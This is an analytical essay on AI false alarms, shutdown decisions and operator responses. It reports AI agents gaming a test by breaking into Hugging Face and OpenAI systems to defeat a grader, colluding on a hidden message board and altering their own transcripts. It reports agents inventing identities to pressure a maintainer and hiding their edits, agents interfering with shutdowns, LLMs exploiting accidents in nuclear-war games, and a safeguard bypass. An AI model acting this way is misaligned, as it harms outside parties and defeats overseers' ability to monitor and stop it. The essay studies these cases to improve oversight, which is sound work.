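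Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. The model learned that this had happened, but its rival saw only the harsher action. The laboratory players at Harvard faced the same uncertainty, except that Payne's models could issue public statements and so could have told the rival about the accident.

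At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. The reasoning Payne quotes is mostly about how to exploit them. Claude wrote that its rival didn't know an escalation had been accidental, and that this might give cover for a deliberate nuclear deployment. Gemini expected an accident to have made it look more reckless than it was, and planned to use that impression to hold on to territory. GPT-5.2 saw a similar opportunity. In another game, Claude worried that an accident might have revealed its reluctance to escalate deliberately.

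This weakens the case for disclosure as a remedy, because a misreading can be useful to a rival. Even an honest statement would have been hard to believe, since a side that escalated deliberately could also have claimed it was an accident.

The worst accidents involved GPT-5.2. In one game, it chose a campaign of several battlefield nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The program raised this by three steps, the most the rules allowed, to all-out nuclear war. In another, it chose a final nuclear warning, and a one-step accident raised that to all-out war too. Payne describes these attacks as GPT-5.2's own choices in some footnotes, but repeatedly calls them accidents in the main text. If the main text is right, accidents caused two of the three all-out attacks in the tournament. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen to move within a few steps of all-out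 war, so a small accident was enough to start it.

Before both attacks, Gemini had predicted something milder. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. It made 241 of the 285 conditional threats that Payne counted, and Gemini had learned to discount them. Gemini noted that this "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted restraint. Operators worn down by false alarms could easily dismiss a real warning in the same way.

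On average, Gemini expected its rivals to be more aggressive than they were, by 55 points on Payne's scale. But it underestimated them by 200 points or more in 8 per cent of its forecasts, so a suspicious player can still be surprised. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals by 43 points on average, and it missed by 200 or more in 11 per cent of its forecasts.

One of Payne's scenarios was in effect a false alarm. The briefing stated that intelligence agencies were highly confident the rival was in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear strike. It added that whoever struck first would probably survive, while whoever hesitated faced annihilation. The scenario resembles Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar, except that the briefing supplied the fear at the outset.

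The outcome depended on which models were playing. Against Gemini, Claude noted that its intelligence reports had significant gaps and warranted only moderate confidence, and wrote that acting on bad information might cause the war it wanted to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then gradually built up pressure and won, so its restraint doesn't look like pure goodwill. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while slowly increasing its actual use of nuclear weapons, and Gemini took the announcements as cover for a bigger strike.

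A visible step back calmed Gemini in one game, and a mismatch between words and actions alarmed it in the other. Both results are what we would expect if assurance matters, but two games are too few to establish that it does.

Threats did little to restrain the models. When one model took an action at the nuclear level, its rival de-escalated on the next turn only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing badly. Payne finds this alarming and suggests training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate.

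The rules of the game might explain much of it. Each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had chosen the more severe action, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won outright, so conceding almost always lost ground. The models avoided total war nearly every time, but a game that rewards the more aggressive move is weak evidence of how willing they would be to back down in a crisis where doing so saves lives.

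The companies have since released newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests leading systems on escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Agents that mistake routine events for threats

Payne's models faced armed rivals, so they had good reason to be suspicious, but an AI agent can also see a threat where there is no opponent. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business for long periods. Each task was simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated as a run went on. In one run, a model treated a routine daily fee as a crime.

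This is close to the mistake the water utility's AI made, and a second sensor wouldn't have helped here either, because the fee really had been charged. One run shows that a model can make this kind of mistake but not how often, and later work hasn't been set up to measure the rate. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year, and its *Arena* version has several agents compete with one machine each. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that tests of this kind score agents mainly by how much money they make, and that final results reveal little about why an agent failed. An agent that reported its landlord to the police would appear in the results only as a poor earner. Reading the logs from *Arena* would be a natural way to look for agents that treat a rival's price cut as sabotage.

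A scheduled shutdown is also an ordinary event for an agent. In a controlled study of 17 models, described by Financial Express, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. The agents interfered more often when the shutdown was harder to reverse.

### Players who didn't know who had attacked

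Humans and AIs can misread each other's attacks. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025) describe an exercise they ran four times, with participants playing senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack, and the players had to work out what it meant for the country, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the President.

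The newsletter *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025) describes a game in which an attack crippled American infrastructure and killed dozens of people, with no obvious culprit. The players' suspects included China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and each would have required a radically different response.

That spread of suspects can weaken deterrence. If the players blame China, they may retaliate against a government that did nothing, and the AI goes unpunished. An AI that expected this would have little to fear from a threat of shutdown, however sensitive the trigger. In the suspicion-score example, misplaced blame lowers the chance that an attack leads to a shutdown without making innocent systems any safer. Baliga and colleagues found much the same in their model of cyberattacks, where blaming the wrong party weakens deterrence of the real attacker.

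The exercise can't show how often people would make the opposite mistake and shut down harmless AI systems after an attack by someone else, because an AI was the culprit in all four runs. To measure false accusations, the researchers would have to run the same attack with terrorists or a foreign government behind it and see how often the players still blamed AI. Four discussions among a few people are also too few to estimate any rate. Such exercises are good at exposing gaps in planning, such as a response that nobody could choose until they knew who the attacker was.

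### What these simulations can and can't show

A language model may recognise that a crisis is invented. Payne's states were named Alpha and Beta, and in one game Claude justified a threat against its rival's cities partly by citing its role as aggressor and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. Real leaders don't get instructions like that, and the justification reads like a player trying to perform an assigned part well. This could bias the results either way. A model that recognises a game might escalate freely because nobody can die, or hold back because it takes the game for a safety test. Lemieux and Abouzeid faced the same ambiguity.

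The stakes are also invented or very small. The players at Harvard took home between 14 and 36 dollars, and RAND's players could recommend a war without suffering its consequences. It isn't clear that the language models in Payne's games had anything at stake, though their written reasoning often used words like "survival". Fear drives the spiral in the earlier calculations, and an ethical experiment can't reproduce that fear in people and may not be able to reproduce it in current models.

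The prompts may also have influenced the results. One of Payne's briefings told the leader that with the regime facing destruction, "all options must be considered", which comes close to inviting nuclear use. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 points in games without a deadline to 200 in games with one. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the deadlines came with different stories.

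His defence is that the three models behaved very differently after reading the same briefings, so the briefings can't have dictated what they did. That is a fair answer about the differences between models, but a weaker one about how much they escalated overall, because a belligerent briefing could make all three escalate more and still leave large differences between them.

The models' explanations also call for some caution. Payne had the models write their assessment before choosing an action, so that they couldn't invent a reason afterwards, and he found that Claude's stated limits matched its behaviour. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its own decline accurately and did little about it, so something besides its written reasoning must have influenced its choices. So when Gemini writes that it struck because the window was closing, that is evidence of its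 motive but not proof.

These problems affect comparisons within an experiment less than they affect the raw numbers. In the Harvard experiment, 66 per cent of players overlooked a first defection, and the share would probably be different among generals. The finding that people are more patient when they know accidents happen is more likely to carry over, because Fudenberg and colleagues ran the same game with no errors, a few errors and many errors. Payne's accident rule applied in all 21 games, so his results don't show how much of the escalation the accidents caused. He could find out fairly easily by replaying the same crises with the accidents switched off, and then again with the rival informed whenever an accident occurs.

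## Alarms, delays and halts in AI companies during 2026

In June and July 2026, people running AI systems had to decide whether an AI's actions were dangerous enough to justify stopping it. Most of the publicly known alarms were justified, but most of the responses came late. The longest series of alarms was at OpenAI, where AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

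### OpenAI's missed chances

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the scores would show the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving each other notes on an internal server that they were meant to use only for downloading software. By 26 May some had also reached the internet, and around that time an internal team saw an agent do so. OpenAI describes no halt in response.

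On 26 June agents took control of the server. The next day a security tool raised an alarm because something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

The warning came within a day and the staff knew its source, but they misjudged what it meant. More sensors would not have helped, as was also true of the NATO exercise of 1983.

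It is hard to say how careless OpenAI's decision was, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so some suspicious traffic is normal, and OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alarms its staff had correctly dismissed. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

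The agents' traffic then overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. Responders discovered the takeover the next day, switched the server off and revoked the agents' access. A rebuilt server went online on 6 July and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again minutes after midnight on 8 July. The pause had given staff time to repair the faults they knew about, but the incident response leaders still didn't realise the agents were working together.

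The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. Most of the activity ended at around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Nobody has explained why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual account activity, which turned out to come from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. OpenAI therefore learned, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, that its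 own agents were probably responsible.

After the alarm on 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Two hours and forty minutes into that delay, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets that OpenAI had stored for its own systems.

OpenAI then halted the models in steps. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. It kept the models in restricted storage rather than deleting them. OpenAI owned the machines and the models were not hiding, yet it overlooked a version for six days. Finding every copy of a system that was hiding would presumably take much longer.

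### What the agents were trying to do

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to OpenAI, and a third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Over six days they analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

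To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret code that proved it had broken into the target software. Within hours, agents could produce the right code for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they assumed in their reasoning that a program would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the code the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked so they could get past it. OpenAI had never implemented the check, and by METR's account the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the codes.

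The agents were therefore acting against a threat that did not exist, like the water utility's AI in the opening example. But they expected a failing mark, so their attack was an attempt to cheat rather than pre-emption. The attempt grew until it reached another company's servers.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious while it mapped out what it could do. This fits METR's view of the motive, but METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined it.

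METR doesn't attribute the agents' behavior to fear of shutdown. Some agents took part in experiments likely to end their own runs so that others could learn how to cheat. One with a very large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had already seen a code it wasn't supposed to have and assumed it would fail whatever it did. Another agent gave up a similar experiment because the experiment might spoil its own result. Both seem to have been protecting their scores more than their survival. When Hugging Face locked the agents out, one guessed that the service was overloaded or down for maintenance and decided to wait. The water utility's AI made the opposite mistake and took maintenance for an attack.

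This is weaker evidence about future systems than it may look. A test run ends when the agent submits its answer, so the agent has little future to protect, unlike a system that expects to run for years. METR also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it lied.

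The incident is more informative about assurance. Under the instructions, agents would fail if they used any flaw other than the specified one, which was a conditional threat of the kind Schelling described. For some tasks, though, the specified flaw could not be exploited, so an agent that obeyed would also fail and had nothing to lose by disobeying. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

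Impossible tasks could also have had this effect by keeping agents working longer, since OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some agents long, solvable tasks and others short, unsolvable ones. Until somebody runs it, the pattern is consistent with the theory that threats need assurance but doesn't prove it.

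### A halt within an hour

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, responded much faster once it had a warning. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on the morning of 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, staff were reading the AI agent's activity, and they found it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm, but the behaviour had started on 25 July.

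AISI had allowed these agents to use the internet, so they had not escaped. In 10 of 122 runs they took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It continued until AISI stopped it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

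Some of AISI's task descriptions contained errors that led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This supports the idea that agents misbehave when following the rules gains them nothing. But in other runs, agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed to complete the task, so giving them a fair chance of passing may reduce such behaviour without ending it.

Ending every run also stopped agents that had done nothing wrong. About 92 per cent of the 122 runs involved no such action, though AISI doesn't say how many were in progress at the time. Halting them all still seems sensible, since a test can be repeated.

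AISI's results also suggest that misconduct isn't always rare, since it occurred in one run in 12. In the suspicion-score example, with a cut-off of 1 and an attack on one day in 1,000, only about one alarm in 190 was real. At AISI's rate, about one in three would be. Operators who give capable models hard tasks with the safeguards off can therefore justify a more sensitive trigger than a company whose AI makes weekly backups.

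### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

One halt that may have been unnecessary didn't concern anything an AI had done on its own initiative. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A small group of partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

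On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic tested weaker models on the same problems. Many found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the company also said it had not been shown evidence of a broad bypass.

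This assessment comes from Anthropic, the company whose product the government had stopped, but others could check it because the weaker models are still available to test. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The end of the controls doesn't show whether the danger was ever serious. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, so officials may have decided that the danger had never been serious or that Anthropic had now fixed it. If Anthropic is right, the bypass was real but posed little danger, like the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass.

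### The halts side by side

The table lists five alarms from June and July. If an alarm concerned actual misconduct by an AI, the time to detect starts at the first known instance of that misconduct.

| Alarm | What people saw | Was the concern real? | Time to detect | Length of halt | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 12 June | Report of a way around safeguards | Disputed; Anthropic says the risk was minor | Within 3 days of release | 18 days, plus a day to restore access | All users lost access; no figure |
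| OpenAI, 27 June | Scan of the internal network | Yes | About 1 day | None | None |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Server failure | Yes | 9 days | About 2 days | None given |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Unusual account activity | Yes | 8 days after the first Hugging Face break-in | Research model stopped from 25 July; no end date given | None given |
| AISI, 28 July | Data leaving through Tor | Yes | About 3 days | No end date given | None given |

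Even the shortest delay at OpenAI did not lead to a halt, so better detection alone would not have prevented the attack. In both cases where agents reached the wider world, outsiders noticed trouble before the operator stopped it. Hugging Face found its intruder before OpenAI did, and people on the software project grew suspicious before AISI ended the run.

The last column is nearly empty. Operators have described the attacks in great detail but have not estimated the losses from halting, although the best cut-off depends partly on how much a needless halt would lose them.

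### How often the alarms are wrong

OpenAI has since made its trigger more sensitive. It now runs more software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of any such sign. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the run continued because OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need proof that nothing was wrong.

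If the rule had applied on 27 June, the run would have stopped two weeks before the break-in, because the alarm was real and nobody could have shown it to be false. On 19 July, the rule would have forced a pause by about 13:00, well before the agents read the stored secrets. Both estimates assume that the rule would have covered those alarms, which came from a different monitoring tool.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but monitoring expanded after an incident can be expected to catch the same incident again. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the software flags harmless work, which matters just as much. If it wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, for example, a million runs would produce 100 false alarms.

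Half an hour may be enough to clear most alarms. The rest would tend to involve long, complicated runs, because those are the hardest to read. Three outside researchers needed six days and a great deal of AI help to get a rough understanding of the July transcripts. A harmless agent whose run was equally complicated would probably be paused.

Anthropic is more open about accepting false alarms. The filters on Fable 5 deliberately block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and the company made this safety margin much larger than for any earlier model. The new filter flags even more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's 99 per cent figure is the detection rate for one technique, and the company gives no false-alarm rate. If few requests use the technique, even a low false-alarm rate would make most blocks mistaken.

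That setting can still be reasonable because the response is mild. Anthropic tells the user about the block and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government's response to the Amazon report had no such middle step, and every user lost access to both models for more than two weeks because of a doubt about one technique.

The clearest false alarms in these reports came from the agents. Some had set up automatic alerts to tell the others when the scoring program ran, but several set off their own by accident and had to post apologies or corrections. Another agent predicted, on very little evidence, that a wave of restarts was coming and told others to prepare. The restarts didn't come as predicted, and other agents quickly pointed out the mistake.

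### What the record may hide

Hart and Goldwater could compare four threat assessments with 3,703 routine conferences because a Senate inquiry had asked for the full count. The AI reports of 2026 cover only the equivalent of the four threat assessments, not the routine cases. A company that pauses a run, finds nothing wrong and restarts it has no victim to notify and little reason to publish anything. It might do this every week without outsiders knowing, so the shortage of published false alarms is very weak evidence that they are rare.

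Real misconduct is probably undercounted. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it also found agents communicating without permission, and the more serious kinds of such communication rose sharply during one run. The agents also tried to change their own records. METR found altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations were all small tests and easy to spot, but METR cannot rule out that it missed better-hidden ones.

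Outside investigators can correct only some of this. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it was aware while drafting that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour back to the training that produced it, which could take weeks or months.

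The delays in the table therefore come mostly from the operators' own accounts. An operator that had reacted even more slowly, or shut down a harmless system in a panic, would have had less reason to publish the dates.

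## Safeguards that make false alarms rarer or less costly

The nuclear powers developed several protections against acting on a false alarm. They designed these protections for missiles, which take a known time to arrive and cannot alter radar data, so some of the protections suit AI systems much better than others.

### What carries over from the nuclear safeguards

Independent sensors exposed the false alarm of November 1979 within minutes. Operators of an AI system could likewise add a second monitor with its own suspicion score. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If the operators act only when both scores exceed 1, the harm from needless shutdowns over 1,000 days falls from 159 units to 25. But they miss more attacks, and the harm from missed attacks rises from 159 units to 292, so the total stays at 317.

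Averaging the two monitors' scores and acting when the average exceeds 1 works better. Each kind of harm then falls to about 79 units, and the AI's margin for holding back (with g = 1, as before) rises from 0.52 to 0.76. A second monitor helps most when weak signs from both monitors are combined, and least when it is used as a veto.

All of this depends on the monitors being independent. Unlike Soviet officers, who could not rewrite an American radar track, OpenAI's agents tampered with some of their own transcripts. Independent evidence about an AI would have to come from something it can't write to, such as a power meter or another company's network logs, and even that would not reveal what the AI intended.

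The staged conferences let officers investigate thousands of odd signals a year without alerting the President. They are harder to apply to AI incidents, which have no fixed deadline like a missile's flight time. In July, agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets within three hours of the alarm. A pause would have to come before deliberation, which is roughly what OpenAI's new half-hour rule requires.

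After June 1980 NORAD replaced the faulty chip and rewrote its test message so that it no longer mentioned missiles. This repair is cheap and easy to copy. Like NORAD's original message, the water utility's work order was a routine notice that looked like a threat. A form with separate entries for a pause, a shutdown and a deletion would have prevented the misreading.

The two superpowers also agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, in a way that could create a risk of nuclear war. A 1976 agreement, first published in the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*, covered messages about such incidents. These agreements did not reassure Brezhnev in November 1979, when a test program running on the wrong computer caused a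 false alarm. The 1971 accord may not even have applied, because such an error is neither an unidentified object nor obviously interference.

Such messages work when the receiver wants the truth and has reason to believe the message. Payne's language models often treated a rival's ignorance of an accident as something to exploit, so an agreed channel between operators and a hostile AI might carry mostly lies. Such a channel looks more promising between companies. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch for three days before they worked out whose agents had intruded.

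The most useful nuclear safeguard for AI is probably the ability to survive a first strike. A country with missiles hidden in submarines does not have to launch on a warning, because it can still retaliate after the warheads land. The equivalent for operators is the ability to regain control after an AI attacks, for instance through manual pump controls that it can't lock. A cut-off of 2 misses half of all attacks and fails to deter on its own. If the operators can still stop the AI and reverse its gains in 80 per cent of missed attacks, only one attack in ten succeeds. The AI's margin for holding back then rises from −0.02 to 0.78, higher than any cut-off achieved without recovery, and a harmless system loses only 2 per cent of its days.

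An AI can't have the same form of protection that missile submarines give a country. Submarines preserve both the country and its power to retaliate. An AI with hidden copies of itself would also have both, which is what operators fear most. But a copy in sealed storage, which neither the AI nor an angry manager can access, lets the system survive a mistake without giving it any power.

### A pause that operators can undo

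Operators have several responses short of deletion, and the mildest is to take away some of the system's tools. Using the mildest response that works reduces the harm from a false alarm, but it also reduces the penalty for a real attack.

The deterrence condition shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of its future that the AI loses when the operators respond to an alarm. A system that holds back loses fs on average. One that attacks loses qs on average, and gains g if nobody notices, which has probability 1 − q. It holds back if

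(q − f)s ≥ (1 − q)g.

With a cut-off of 1 and g = 1, s must be at least 0.23. A pause that takes away 1 per cent of the AI's future deters only attacks that would gain it about 4 per cent or less. So the objection that mild penalties deter less is correct if the pause is the only consequence.

Suppose instead that each alarm leads to that 1 per cent pause and then to an inquiry. The investigators identify 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly condemn 5 per cent of the harmless systems, and the operators permanently shut down only condemned systems. A harmless system now loses less than 1 per cent of its future on average, compared with 16 per cent when every alarm meant a shutdown. The AI's margin for holding back barely changes, from 0.52 to 0.51. The operators could also use a more sensitive trigger. A cut-off of 0 raises the margin to 0.73, although they would then pause a harmless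 system every second day.

This arrangement also reduces the fear that could make an AI strike first. With one test at a cut-off of 1, an AI would need a 99 per cent chance of success before trying to disable the switch was worthwhile, up from 84 per cent.

Baliga and colleagues' warning about mild weapons still applies, because the numbers hold only if a confirmed attack leads to a shutdown. They also depend on good investigators, and 90 per cent may be too high for runs as complicated as OpenAI's in July.

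### Whether an AI could have a right to a hearing

An AI can count on its stored copy only if somebody stops its owner from deleting that copy. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, consider making preservation a legal right. They reply to critics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who worry that rights for AI would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon don't think current systems qualify for such rights, and they don't recommend building any that would.

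Alexander and Simon suppose that a future AI that counted as a person would have a right to continued existence, which deletion would violate. Suspension would restrict only its liberty, provided the operators stored both its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) and its current state, so that it could resume where it left off. Governments can already restrict people's liberty to protect the public, through quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary commitment to hospital, as long as they follow a fair procedure. Courts also look for the least restrictive measure that would work, and Alexander and Simon think that for almost every danger this would be a suspension.

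Under one proposal, a trusted monitoring AI without rights of its own would immediately suspend any system that showed certain published signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. Because the suspended system couldn't attend, a representative it had chosen in advance would speak for it. The board could restore the system or keep it suspended, subject to appeal and periodic review, and the government might have to justify each extension. Deletion, if allowed at all, would come only after a trial for serious harm the system had already done.

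The strongest objection is that procedure takes time, and an AI that is copying itself onto other people's servers would keep doing so during a hearing. But in this scheme the hearing comes after the suspension, as it can for a traveller in quarantine, and Alexander and Simon note that the law already relaxes some protections when a threat is immediate. So the objection fails against an ordinary suspension, but it still applies when an ordinary suspension is impossible. If the only way to stop the system is to cut the power to a datacentre, there may be no time to save its state, and the emergency measure could destroy what the right was meant to protect.

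Making shutdowns reversible should make an AI less willing to fight. Alexander and Simon cite the off-switch game to support this, but Saklakov's model fits better because its AI wants to keep running. In that model, with a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, the AI would give up about 49 steps' worth of reward to escape the risk if shutdowns were permanent, but only about 8 if each lasted ten steps. Making shutdowns temporary therefore reduces the incentive to escape roughly as much as making permanent ones ten times rarer.

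That calculation applies to an AI that values its own running time. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep and say that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities, which is doubtful for a system with goals in the outside world. The water utility's AI would lose a month of keeping the reservoirs full for every month in storage. They also accept that a court might order retraining, under strict scrutiny. An AI that wants to go on pursuing its present goals may regard retraining as little better than deletion, for the same reason Salib and Goldstein expect it to resist being replaced. A promise to preserve its goals too would reassure it more, but those goals may be what made it dangerous.

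The AI would also have to believe the promise. Salib and Goldstein's doubts about a right not to be shut down apply less here, because storing systems is less of a burden on humans than keeping them running. Anthropic set a precedent in 2025 when, as Alexander and Simon point out, it committed to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company. But Alexander and Simon want more than the weights preserved, and companies can fail or change their minds.

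The scheme acts on predicted danger, which Alexander and Simon consider its most controversial part. Like any monitor, one that suspends systems before they have done harm will have false alarms. The hearing would not reduce their number, but it would limit how long each one lasts.

### The shutdown proposals of 2026

American lawmakers are considering narrower measures that give AI systems no rights. Three proposals differ mainly in who holds the switch.

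| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The company that develops the AI | State officials, if the company can't or won't act |
| On what evidence | A finding that a "covered incident" has occurred | The company's own judgement | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
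| For how long | No fixed limit | As long as the company chooses | Until the imminent danger has passed |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | No order to appeal against | To a court, which can suspend the order |
| Status | Introduced in the House in July | Fast-track blocked in the Senate in September | Draft legislation in November |

The most detailed text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users and shut their systems down. After an incident covered by the bill, the Secretary could order them to do so, or to take a milder step, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so a mistaken order could be reversed.

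Under the bill, an order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary then has five days to decide. No reply counts as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore get its answer a week after the order, from the same official who gave it. Only the company can appeal, so a hospital that had lost the AI it relied on could not do so itself.

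The definition of a covered incident is both too broad and too narrow. It includes an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but also any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that last category covers a customer-service bot that has learned to keep people talking, although the Secretary's response would still have to be proportionate. Yet the definition excludes structured testing, and the law would apply only to companies that sell access to their technology and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test, mostly of an unreleased model, OpenAI's lawyers would have had a good argument that the Secretary had no power to intervene.

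Officials also can't issue the order until an incident has occurred. This makes false alarms rarer, but it doesn't stop an attack that succeeds at the first attempt. Under the bill, the Secretary would consider requiring companies to have graduated measures, such as slowing a system or switching off one of its abilities, for use when there is evidence of a credible risk.

The AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch operated by its developer, not the federal government, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September its sponsor, the Republican John Kennedy, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee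 to study the risks instead. A House bill of the same name followed on 24 September.

A company knows its system better than any official does and bears much of the loss from a needless shutdown, so it has good reason to avoid false alarms. The prospect of that loss may also lead it to wait too long, as OpenAI did in June.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required a shutdown capability. His order of 18 September 2026 asked state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, but it did not require a shutdown capability either. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) names the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services as the bodies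 responsible.

Of the three proposals, California's has the most careful protections against error. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes an order that takes effect at once, though the developer can ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate every order afterward, and if it published the results, outsiders would learn how often officials had been wrong.

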